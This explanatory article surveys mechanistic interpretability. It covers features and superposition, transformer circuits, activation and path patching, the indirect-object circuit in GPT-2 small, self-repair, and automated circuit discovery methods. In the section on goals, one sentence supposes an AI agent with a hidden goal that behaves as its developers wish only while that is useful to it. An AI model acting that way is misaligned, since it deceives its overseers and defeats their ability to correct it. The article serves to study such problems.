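# Finding the circuit behind a specific behaviour or goal, compared with general interpretability of neural networks

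## What circuits, features and goals are

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by examining the computations inside it. A neural network turns inputs into outputs through many layers of simple arithmetic that depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights. Developers choose a training procedure that adjusts the weights until the outputs are good, which gives them a working system but no description of how it works. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) counts such a system as understood when knowledge of its mechanisms lets researchers predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve another practical aim, such as controlling it more precisely.

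Some researchers pick one behaviour of a network and search for the parts that cause it. Others try to break the whole network into understandable parts before they pick any behaviour. Both groups need some idea of what a network's parts are.

### Inside a transformer

Most current work concerns transformers, the type of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model receives text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The natural next word is "Mary". The example is useful because the right answer is clear, GPT-2 small usually finds it, and how it does so is not obvious from its inputs and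 outputs.

The model first converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. These vectors are the starting value of the residual stream. Every later part of the model reads from the stream, computes something, and adds its result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all the layers pass information through it. The vector at each token has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

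Two kinds of component do the processing. The first, the attention head, moves information from one token's position to another's. It assigns a weight to each position in the text so far, transforms a copy of what the stream holds at each one, and adds the weighted sum to the stream at the current position. Different sets of parameters determine where the head reads from and what it copies, so researchers can study the two separately.

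An MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector h by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function σ to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix:

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

The numbers in the middle, after σ and before W₂, are the block's neurons. A block typically has about four times as many neurons as the stream has entries. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, a full layer of the transformer then does this:

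h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here Attn(h) is the sum of the outputs of all the heads in that layer. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and an MLP block, so it has 144 heads in total. Because each step only adds to the stream, the final stream equals the original token vectors plus everything the heads and MLP blocks wrote. A last matrix converts the final vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call this additive picture central to the field because it lets researchers split the computation into contributions from individual components.

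However, what a head in the tenth layer adds depends on what earlier layers have already put into the stream, so a list of contributions does not explain how the model works. To explain that, researchers draw a computational graph. Its nodes are the components, and an edge runs from one node to another when the second reads what the first wrote. Information flows only forward, so the graph has no loops.

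An activation is the value that some part of the network takes on a particular input. Examples include the output of a head, the state of the stream after layer five, and the number at one neuron. Unlike the weights, activations change from sentence to sentence.

### Features and superposition

Engineers designed heads and MLP blocks, but the learned computation may not make sense to a person when it is divided into those parts. Many researchers therefore work with features, which are properties of the input or of the computation that the network represents. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the token "dog", from which a model might extract "animal", "pet" and "has four legs".

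A feature often corresponds to a direction in the activations, meaning a fixed pattern across many numbers that can be present to a greater or lesser degree. If feature 1 has direction d₁ and strength x₁ on some input, and so on for the others, then the activation is roughly

x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + x₃d₃ + …

In the classic example from word vectors, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen". Barez and colleagues treat this linearity as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list known counterexamples.

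The definition of a feature is still unsettled. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three working definitions and advised against committing to one too early. Barez and colleagues set two conditions. The activation must predict whether the concept is present, and changing the activation must change the model's behaviour with respect to that concept. The second condition matters because a network's activations can contain information that the network doesn't use.

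The simplest arrangement would be one neuron per feature. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons that came close to this in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, including a family of neurons that each respond to curves at a particular angle. They also found polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. One responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. The images they generated to excite that neuron as strongly as possible showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, rather than a subtle quality that cats and cars share. Polysemantic neurons make a network hard to interpret because if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, a single weight represents 25 possible connections.

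One hypothesis about why this happens is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by having features share neurons. This is possible because a space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. Sharing causes interference, because each active feature makes some of the others look slightly active too. The interference is small if most features are absent most of the time.

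Olah and colleagues saw what looked like superposition in InceptionV1. One layer contains a neuron that detects cars, and the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly respond to dogs. Later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two rarely appear in the same place.

Two years later, *Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrated the effect under controlled conditions, using very small networks trained to compress five artificial features into two numbers and then recover all five. The network kept only the two most important features when the features were present most of the time, but stored more when they were rare, with some interference between them. Purely linear versions never stored more than two. Doing so required a nonlinear step at the output, which can filter out small amounts of noise.

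So superposition can occur, but whether it explains polysemantic neurons in large language models is unsettled. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks. Barez and colleagues still class the explanation as a hypothesis in 2026, partly because polysemantic neurons can also arise when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. The question matters because superposition is a large part of the reason researchers use sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to split activations into features.

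### Circuits

A circuit is a set of nodes in a network's computational graph, together with the connections between them, that accounts for something the network does. For example, the car neuron in InceptionV1 takes input from window features in the upper part of its field of view and wheel features in the lower part. The weights between these features and the neuron amount to a small procedure for recognising a car.

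The idea in its present form comes from *Zoom In*, which Olah and colleagues published in March 2020 while at OpenAI. They compared their method to early microscopy and made three claims that they called speculative: features are the basic units of neural networks, weights connect features into circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different networks. They had only anecdotal evidence for the third. Circuits appealed to them because claims about circuits can be proved false. Precise claims about the behaviour of a whole network are hard even to state, but someone who understands a small circuit should be able to predict what will change when its weights are edited. They accepted that claims about circuits are much narrower in scope.

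In December 2021 Elhage and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, applied the idea to transformers. They started with models that had at most two layers, with attention heads but no MLP blocks, and described the lack of MLP blocks as a major weakness. In these models they found the induction circuit, now a standard example, which continues a sequence that has already occurred. Suppose the text contains "Mr Dursley", split into the tokens "Mr", "D", "urs" and "ley", and later comes to "Mr D" again. A head in the first layer has added to each position a record of the previous token, so the position of "urs" records that "D" came before it. At the later "D", a head in the second layer gives most weight to the position with the matching record and copies "urs" forward as the prediction. Neither head could do this alone, so an explanation of the circuit has to include the connection between them.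 Because the second head needs the first one's output, these circuits appeared only in models with at least two attention layers.

Researchers have since used the word "circuit" more loosely. Olah and colleagues used features as the nodes of a circuit, while Wang and colleagues used attention heads and noted that their definition was coarser. Heads are easy to list, but Sharkey and colleagues point out that they, too, can have several unrelated functions, so a circuit of heads may still contain parts that nobody can describe simply. Circuits also differ in scope. Some are meant to cover a whole set of inputs, such as every sentence of the Mary-and-John type, while others cover only how the network arrived at its output for one prompt.

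Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) use an even more modest working definition in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, where a circuit is a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task. The definition doesn't require the subgraph to be unique. They repeatedly extracted circuits for one copying task and got subgraphs that differed in structure but did the same job, so "the circuit" for a behaviour may be one of several.

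### Starting from a behaviour or from the whole network

A researcher who starts from a behaviour first has to define it, for example as giving the right name across a few hundred sentences like the one about Mary and John. The researcher then looks for the components that matter, often through activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with its value from another input and measures how the output changes. Because the behaviour is already defined, the researcher can test whether the proposed circuit still produces the right name on its own. However, this approach doesn't provide information about behaviours that nobody thought to define.

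General decomposition starts from the whole network rather than from a chosen behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues describe three steps: splitting the network into simpler parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing those hypotheses. If the tests fail, either the split or the descriptions have to change. Their main argument for taking on this larger job is that networks may solve problems in ways no person would guess. For example, a small transformer learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using a Fourier transform, a method based on waves, which researchers recognised only in retrospect. Someone looking for the carrying of digits would not have found it.

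Rai and colleagues make a similar distinction within the study of features. A targeted study tests whether an activation encodes a particular feature, such as "this is Python code", while an open-ended study looks for all the features that the activation encodes. They add that the boundary between starting from the top and starting from the bottom often blurs in practice. One reason is that a search for the circuit behind "Mary" must begin with some decomposition of the network into nodes, usually the one that the architecture supplies. Another is that a complete list of features would not by itself explain why the model wrote "Mary".

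### Features, circuits and goals as levels of explanation

A researcher studying the sentence with Mary and John can ask which features are active as the network processes it, which circuit produces the answer "Mary", and what goal, if any, that answer serves.

Features, circuits and goals each support a different kind of prediction. A researcher who knows a feature can predict which inputs will activate it and roughly how the output will shift if someone strengthens or suppresses it. A researcher who knows the circuit can predict what will happen when a particular head or connection is removed, at least on the kind of input for which the circuit was found. A goal-level explanation predicts behaviour from an outcome that the network represents and acts to bring about, so it should still work in new circumstances where the old means to that outcome are unavailable and the network has to find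 others.

The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that knowing which concepts are active in a system is not enough to know its goals. A system in which "kill" and "humans" are both active could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even knowing the full proposition is not enough, because a system that represents an earthquake might believe that one has happened or might be aiming to cause one, and these lead to very different actions. Chalmers does not limit goals to systems with minds. On his view, a thermostat plausibly represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal that it be 70.

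A language model's training objective, predicting the next word, is distinct from any goal the model may have, meaning an outcome that it represents and acts to bring about. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) shows how much researchers can predict from the training objective without looking inside the network. A model trained on next-word prediction should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where that ought to make no difference. In an experiment that the paper cites, GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29. The prediction was successful, but it follows from how the model was trained and gives no reason to think that GPT-4 has a goal in this sense.

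There is still no agreed test for goals in that stronger sense. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) observes that attributing goals to an agent helps to explain and predict what it does, but that there is no established method for doing so reliably. Behaviour alone can mislead, because an agent may fail to reach its goal for lack of ability, and an agent with a different goal may behave as its developers wish for as long as that is useful to it. This is a reason to examine the network's internals, but *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises a difficulty with that too. A mouse can be directed towards cheese without having the whole goal in its head, because the environment partly defines the goal. If the same holds for neural networks, a search of the activations could miss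 a goal that the system pursues.

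## Stating the behaviour and measuring its causes

Researchers found the first circuits in language models by hand. They chose a behaviour, wrote prompts that produce it and matched prompts that do not, and picked a metric for the output. Then they changed activations inside the model to see which changes affected the metric. Algorithms now do much of the searching, but a person still chooses the behaviour, prompts and metric first, and these choices affect which circuit the algorithm finds.

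### Writing the prompts

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) defines a behaviour by input-output pairs on a specific dataset. The definition includes the dataset because the same part of a network can do different things on different kinds of text.

Wang and colleagues call the task in the sentence about Mary and John indirect object identification, or IOI. John is the subject of the last clause, and the right answer is Mary, the indirect object. They wrote 15 templates and filled them at random from 100 first names and short lists of places and objects. Each of these words is a single token, which keeps positions aligned across sentences. The names appear in both orders, so always picking the first one would not work. In 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the subject's name.

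Each of these clean prompts must be paired with a corrupted prompt that differs from it in a chosen respect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain why with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The activations on this prompt carry information about the language, the landmark and the kind of statement. Comparing it with "The Louvre is in" picks out the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while comparing it with the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" picks out those that deal with the language. A comparison doesn't reveal parts that treat both prompts alike.

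In the IOI task, changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. Replacing the names with three unrelated ones removes the repetition, so no single answer is right. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that the choice of which names to change affects the result. When they corrupted only the second "John", patching missed most of the three heads that copy the answer to the output. When they corrupted the first two names instead, almost every variant of the method found all three.

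Some earlier studies made the corrupted prompt by adding random noise to the vectors of the key tokens. On clean prompts, the three copying heads put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. With noise added, they put 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the wrong one, which suggests that the noise both removed information and disrupted how the heads work. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend replacing words with similar ones wherever possible.

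### Measuring the output

Researchers call the model's final score for a token its logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The main measure for IOI is the logit difference:

LD = logit(Mary) − logit(John)

A positive logit difference means that "Mary" is more probable than "John". GPT-2 small's average is 3.56. A component that raises every name equally leaves the difference unchanged, which makes the measure useful for studying why the model writes "Mary" rather than "John". The measure also suits the architecture, because each component adds its output to the residual stream and so contributes a roughly fixed amount to the difference.

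Probability doesn't add up this way. Suppose "Mary" and "John" were the only possible tokens. Raising the logit difference from −2 to 0 would raise the probability of "Mary" from 12% to 50%, but raising the difference from 3 to 5 would raise the probability only from 95% to 99%. Probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, corruption had already cut the probability of the right name to 3%, so no component could lower it by more than that, and the effect of one harmful head was visible in the logit difference but not in the probability.

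A third measure, KL divergence, compares the whole output distribution P with the one from the clean run:

D(P_clean ‖ P) = Σ P_clean(t) log [P_clean(t) / P(t)]

The sum runs over every token t. KL divergence measures any change in the output, including changes unrelated to the names.

Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several measures, and trust the logit difference most when the measures disagree. However, the logit difference can mislead on a corrupted prompt, where the model favours the wrong name. A change that merely damages the model can lower the wrong name's logit and so look like an improvement. Checking each name's logit separately guards against this.

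### Activation patching

The researcher now runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the clean prompt and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the corrupted prompt and the researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one activation with its value from the clean run.

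The table illustrates this for one attention head, using invented numbers. The corrupted prompt changes the second "John" to "Mary". The last row shows the reverse experiment, which puts the head's corrupted value into a clean run.

| Run | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| Corrupted | 12 | 14 | −2 |
| Corrupted, with the head's clean value | 13 | 13 | 0 |
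| Clean, with the head's corrupted value | 14.5 | 12.5 | 2 |

To compare heads and prompts, researchers divide the change by the full gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted) = (0 − (−2)) / (3 − (−2)) = 0.4

The head's clean value restores 40% of the gap, an effect of 0.4. An effect of 1 would mean full restoration, 0 no change, and a negative value would mean the head pushes the output towards the wrong name. The researcher repeats the experiment for every head and averages each head's effect over many prompts.

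Denoising puts clean activations into a corrupted run to test whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising puts corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether the clean activations are necessary to maintain it. In the invented example, noising lowers the logit difference from 3 to 2, a drop equal to 20% of the gap.

Heimersheim and Nanda stress that noising and denoising are not symmetric. Suppose components A and B both feed component C, which produces the output. If C needs both signals, noising either A or B breaks the behaviour, but denoising A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted. If C needs only one of them, denoising either A or B restores the behaviour, but noising A alone does nothing because B still supplies the signal. The invented head's results, 40% under denoising and 20% under noising, would fit a case where another head can do part of the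 same job.

A sufficient component may also be only the last step of a longer process. In another of their examples, an imaginary model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. Denoising the neuron alone restores "Prize", because its clean value already reflects the head's output. A researcher who used only denoising would miss the head.

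### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Ablation also tests whether a part is necessary. Zero ablation sets the part's output to zero, mean ablation sets it to an average over a reference set, and resample ablation sets it to its value on another input. Resample ablation with a matched prompt is the same as noising.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a head writes 11 in some direction when the answer is "Mary" and 9 when it is "John". The average of 10 might mean "a name comes next", with only the difference of 2 indicating which name. On a "Mary" prompt, mean ablation replaces the 11 with 10, which removes the choice of name and keeps the rest. Resample ablation from a "John" prompt replaces it with 9, which supplies the wrong name. Zero ablation replaces it with 0, which removes the "a name comes next" signal as well.

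Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all such interventions on one scale, where 1 is the clean value, 0 is the midpoint between the values on the two prompts and −1 is a complete swap. The mean ablation above is a dose of 0 and the resample ablation is a dose of −1, but the zero ablation is a dose of −10, far outside the head's normal range. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component.

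Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zero ablation and chose mean ablation instead. They took their averages from sentences with three unrelated names, because averages over ordinary IOI sentences would have preserved the information that one name appears twice. They also averaged within each template to keep the grammar intact.

The choice of ablation method can change the circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives an example from a small transformer built to run a known program, so the true circuit should be beyond dispute. One connection carries only the positions of the tokens. The circuit needs this connection under zero ablation but not under resample ablation, which replaces the positions with identical ones from another input.

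Larger circuits show the same dependence. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that circuits needed more components to perform well under zero ablation than under mean ablation. In *Circuit Compositions* (2024), a study of string editing, the two methods gave similar results for operations on two strings but not for operations on one. A claim that a component is necessary is therefore incomplete unless the researcher states what replaced the component.

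### Path patching

Patching a head changes the input of every later component that reads from it. The result therefore can't distinguish a head that acts directly on the output from one that acts through another head. Path patching changes only what one component, the receiver, gets from another, the sender. Wang and colleagues introduced it in this form, with four runs of the model:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and save the activations.
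2. Do the same on the altered prompt.
3. Run the original prompt again with the sender's altered output. Hold every other head at its original value, and record the input that the receiver would now get.
4. Run the original prompt once more, give the receiver this recorded input, and let everything after it recompute normally.

The change in logit difference measures how important that route is. Routes through MLP blocks count as direct because only the attention heads stay fixed in the third run.

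Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the method to any set of paths. The researcher lists the paths that supposedly matter, feeds a different input through all the others, and measures how far the output moves. They express the result as

proportion explained = 1 − (average change under the hypothesis) / (average change if no listed path mattered)

Researchers used path patching to test the standard account of induction, in which one head records the previous token and a later head uses that record to continue a repeated sequence. Even in a small two-layer model without MLP blocks, the simplest version of this account explained only 28.2% of what the induction heads contributed. A refined version explained 48.6%, mainly by adding routes through other first-layer heads for information about the current token.

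### The indirect object identification circuit

As far as Wang and colleagues knew, their 2022 IOI study was the largest attempt at the time to reverse-engineer a natural behaviour of a language model from input to output. They started at the output and worked backwards. The study became the standard example for later work.

The researchers first used path patching to find heads that directly affect the final logits, replacing activations with those from altered sentences that contained three unrelated names. Patching heads 9.6 (head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero), 9.9 and 10.0 caused a large drop in the logit difference. On average, these heads put 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. To test whether they copy names in general, the researchers simulated each head reading a single name and checked which tokens its output favoured. The name was among the top five more than 95%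 of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called these three the Name Mover Heads. Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised the logit difference, so these two normally push the model away from the right answer.

The next step was to explain why the Name Movers read from "Mary" and not "John". Each head computes a vector, called a query, that helps determine which positions it reads from. Path patching into the Name Movers' queries identified four earlier heads, called S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject). Patching all four shifted the Name Movers' attention towards "John". The S-Inhibition Heads write two signals, one for the name "John" and one for the position where "John" first appeared.

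To separate these signals, the researchers patched in outputs from sentences where one or both were reversed. The results roughly followed

LD ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

where each signal is 1 when correct and −1 when reversed. GPT-2 small thus relies more on where the repeated name first appeared than on what the name is. Tracing the position signal further back led to the Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token Heads. The table lists them with the rest of the circuit, including the Backup Name Movers, which the researchers found in a separate experiment.

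| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | Record, just after the first "John", that "John" came before |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | Look back from the second "John" to the first and copy its position |
| Induction | 4 | Do the same job, using the Previous Token Heads' record |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | Carry this information to the end of the sentence and turn the Name Movers away from "John" |
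| Name Mover | 3 | Read "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Read "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Raise the logit of "Mary" when the Name Movers are missing |

The circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads. They carry out a procedure that a person can follow: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the remaining one. Wang and colleagues speculated that the Negative Name Movers limit the model's loss when it makes confident mistakes.

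They then scored the circuit in three ways. Let F be the average logit difference, M the whole model, and C the circuit with all other heads mean-ablated.

A circuit is faithful if it performs as well as the model. The gap between their scores, |F(M) − F(C)|, was 0.46, or 13% of the model's score of 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

A circuit is complete if it includes everything the model uses. To test this, the researcher removes the same set of heads K from the circuit C and the full model M, then checks that |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| stays small. If the circuit lacks a backup component that the model has, the model will keep working after a removal that breaks the circuit. There are too many possible sets to test them all. The gap was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads, but a step-by-step search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly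 as large as the original logit difference, so the circuit failed the hardest version of the test.

A circuit is minimal if it contains no unnecessary heads. To test this, the researchers looked, for each head v in the circuit C, for a set K of other heads whose removal made v's contribution visible. They measured that contribution as the change in logit difference when v was also removed, |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)|. Every head contributed at least 1% of the original logit difference. This is a low threshold, and some of the backup heads were only just above it.

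The researchers also tried a smaller circuit with no backup or negative heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, so it looked at least as good as the 26-head circuit when judged by faithfulness alone. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads showed that it was incomplete. Later studies raised further doubts about this circuit and about how much researchers can conclude from such scores.

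The circuit led to a successful prediction. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, an extra sentence that repeats the correct answer, "Mary", should cause more errors. With that sentence added, the model rated "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John caused no such increase. The authors acknowledged that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

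Their account also leaves out the MLP blocks. Removing any single block after the first did little harm, but removing all of them together made the model unable to do the task.

### Backup heads and self-repair

The Name Movers are the heads that write the answer, but when Wang and colleagues removed all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. A second round of path patching showed that other heads had made up for the loss, and the researchers named eight of them Backup Name Movers. The removal experiment alone would have made the original three heads seem almost irrelevant.

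Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured this again in their own set-up. Removing the three Name Movers changed a logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28. Removing them together with the eight backups had 1.9 times the summed effect of removing each head alone. This matches the earlier case in which C needs a signal from either A or B, so removing one has little effect while the other remains.

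Wang and colleagues suspected that this compensation came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so might encourage it to develop backups. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. After they removed an attention layer in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

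Measuring self-repair requires two quantities. A head's direct effect is the amount that its own output adds to the logit of the correct token. Its total effect, which ablation measures, also includes every change in later components. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between them:

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

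If a head directly adds 0.5 to a logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Researchers have found self-repair on ordinary text in models of several families and sizes, though it was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token.

Some self-repair comes from normalisation rather than backup heads. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the division leaves the remaining contributions larger. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for possibly 30% of self-repair. Another part comes from neurons that normally cancel some of a head's output. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3x.

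Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation, but Ahmad and colleagues argue that this kind of constant opposition explains it. They varied the strength of an intervention instead of removing a component entirely. The response of a component that switches on only after a loss should stay flat and then rise, while a component that always opposes the signal should respond linearly. Of the 81 later components and directions they tested in four models, 68 responded in proportion to the strength of the intervention, and 52 of those opposed the signal. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads their method could be applied to fitted the same pattern.

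That is good evidence, at least for those seven heads, against the idea that backups are dormant parts that become active. It doesn't yet establish a universal mechanism, because three of the ten IOI heads did not fit and the researchers had selected the 81 candidates for their connection to words about truth and falsehood.

Self-repair, whatever its cause, makes ablation understate a part's importance. Rushing and Nanda think this is often tolerable in circuit work, where the only question is whether a part belongs in the circuit. A few parts usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out after partial repair, but borderline parts can be misclassified.

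Backup heads are harder to find, because removing one from an intact model may change nothing. Gong and colleagues therefore measure the effect of ablating each head twice, once with the known heads present and once with them removed, and rank heads by how much the effect increases. They scored the ranking by the probability that it places a known IOI backup above another head; a random ranking would score 0.5. Their method scored 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. It works only after a researcher has found the main heads, because it requires removing them.

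## Searching for the circuit automatically

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit through a long series of path-patching experiments, choosing each one after seeing the results of the last. GPT-2 small has only 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks, but it has far more connections between them. A head reads from the residual stream to form its query, its keys (which it compares with the query to decide where to look) and its values (what it copies), so researchers usually count three inputs per head. Counting layers from zero, the heads in layer l can read from 1 + 13l earlier nodes: the token vectors, plus 12 heads and an MLP block for each earlier layer. The layer's own MLP block can also read from the 12 heads beside it. Another 157 edges run into the final logits, so the total is

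Σ [36(1 + 13l) + 13(1 + l)] + 157 = 32,491

where the sum runs from l = 0 to l = 11. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, give the same total. Nobody is going to plan 32,491 experiments by hand, and larger models have many more edges.

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated the repeated patching used to remove the parts of a network that a behaviour doesn't need. A person still has to work out what each remaining component does.

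### Removing edges one at a time

Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), works backwards from the output:

1. Start with the full graph G as the current circuit H, and order the nodes from the output back to the input.
2. At each node, take the incoming edges one by one. Replace what the edge carries with its value on the corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how much further this moves the output from the full model's output. If D(G ‖ H without the edge) − D(G ‖ H) is less than a threshold τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise restore it.
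4. Continue until every node has had its turn.

D is the KL divergence, averaged over the prompts. Each test runs on whatever graph remains, so the order of the tests can affect which circuit ACDC finds. If either of two heads can do a job alone, ACDC removes whichever it tests first and keeps the other, so the circuit works but lacks the backup head that the model has. Conmy and colleagues found in one experiment that the order changed their results.

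ACDC did well on the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. It kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges, all of which belonged to the circuit that researchers had earlier found by hand. It was less reliable on other tasks. On IOI, it missed the heads that reduce the model's preference for the right answer when it used logit difference as the metric. With KL divergence, it found them only at very small thresholds. On two tiny transformers built to run known programs, it did poorly when it replaced activations with those from corrupted prompts, but recovered the exact circuit when it replaced them with zeros.

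### Scoring every edge at once

ACDC needs a new run of the model for every edge it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, avoided this by estimating the effect of each patch instead of carrying it out. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), relies on gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the measure M changes when an activation changes slightly, and a single backward pass through the network computes it for every activation. For an edge from sender u to receiver v,

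score(u → v) = (z′_u − z_u) · ∂M/∂x_v

Here z_u is the sender's output on the clean prompt, z′_u is its output on the corrupted prompt, and x_v is the receiver's input on the clean prompt. If the sender's output is a single number that falls from 4 to 1, and the gradient at the receiver is 0.5, the estimated change in M is −3 × 0.5 = −1.5.

One backward pass is enough because a receiver's input is the sum of its senders' outputs. A small change to that input has the same effect on M whichever sender it came from, so all the edges into a receiver share one gradient. The researcher then ranks the edges by the size of their scores and keeps the top k.

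Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on three behaviours for which people had already found circuits. EAP matched those circuits better than ACDC did on two of the three. But its estimates for individual edges were poor. In a small model that completes Python documentation, EAP scores explained only 27% of the variation in the effects of real patching, and on average they were about twice as large as they should have been. A rough ranking was evidently enough to separate most of the important edges from the rest. Syed and colleagues suggest running EAP first to discard most of the graph, then running ACDC on what remains. This combination beat EAP alone in their test.

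### Flat gradients and EAP-IG

The linear estimate fails badly when the measure has levelled off. Suppose M equals an activation z up to 2.5 and stays at 2.5 for any larger z. On the clean prompt z is 5, and on the corrupted prompt it is 0. Actually patching the activation would lower M from 2.5 to 0. But the gradient at z = 5 is 0, so EAP gives the edge a score of −5 × 0 = 0.

Hanna and colleagues repaired this with integrated gradients, a technique that others had developed for measuring the importance of input words. EAP-IG blends the token vectors of the corrupted and clean prompts in m steps, computes the gradient at each step, and averages:

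score(u → v) = (z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σ ∂M/∂x_v, with the gradient taken at s′ + (k/m)(s − s′)

The sum runs from k = 1 to m. Here s stands for the clean prompt's token vectors and s′ for the corrupted prompt's. If z rises evenly in the example, five steps put it at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The gradients there are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.4, so the score is −5 × 0.4 = −2. This is close to the true value of −2.5, and more steps would bring it closer. Hanna and colleagues chose five steps.

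The same fix makes KL divergence usable. On the clean prompt, the model's divergence from itself is zero, the lowest possible value, so the gradient is also zero and EAP would score every edge 0. Blended prompts give nonzero gradients.

In tests on six behaviours in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were always at least as faithful as EAP's. The gap was large for subject–verb agreement (choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet"), where EAP's circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 edges. EAP had scored the edge from the token vectors to the first MLP block too low, and that behaviour needs this edge. But on IOI, both methods levelled off at about 0.6 of the model's performance when they used the logit difference, while circuits chosen by real patching soon passed 0.8.

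EAP-IG also gives every gradient along the path equal weight, even if most of the activation's change happens in one short stretch. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) introduces CEAP, a variant that instead multiplies each gradient by the amount the activation changes during that step. CEAP needs about as much computation as EAP-IG, and the sets of edges it selects are at least as stable, and often more stable, when researchers draw new prompts.

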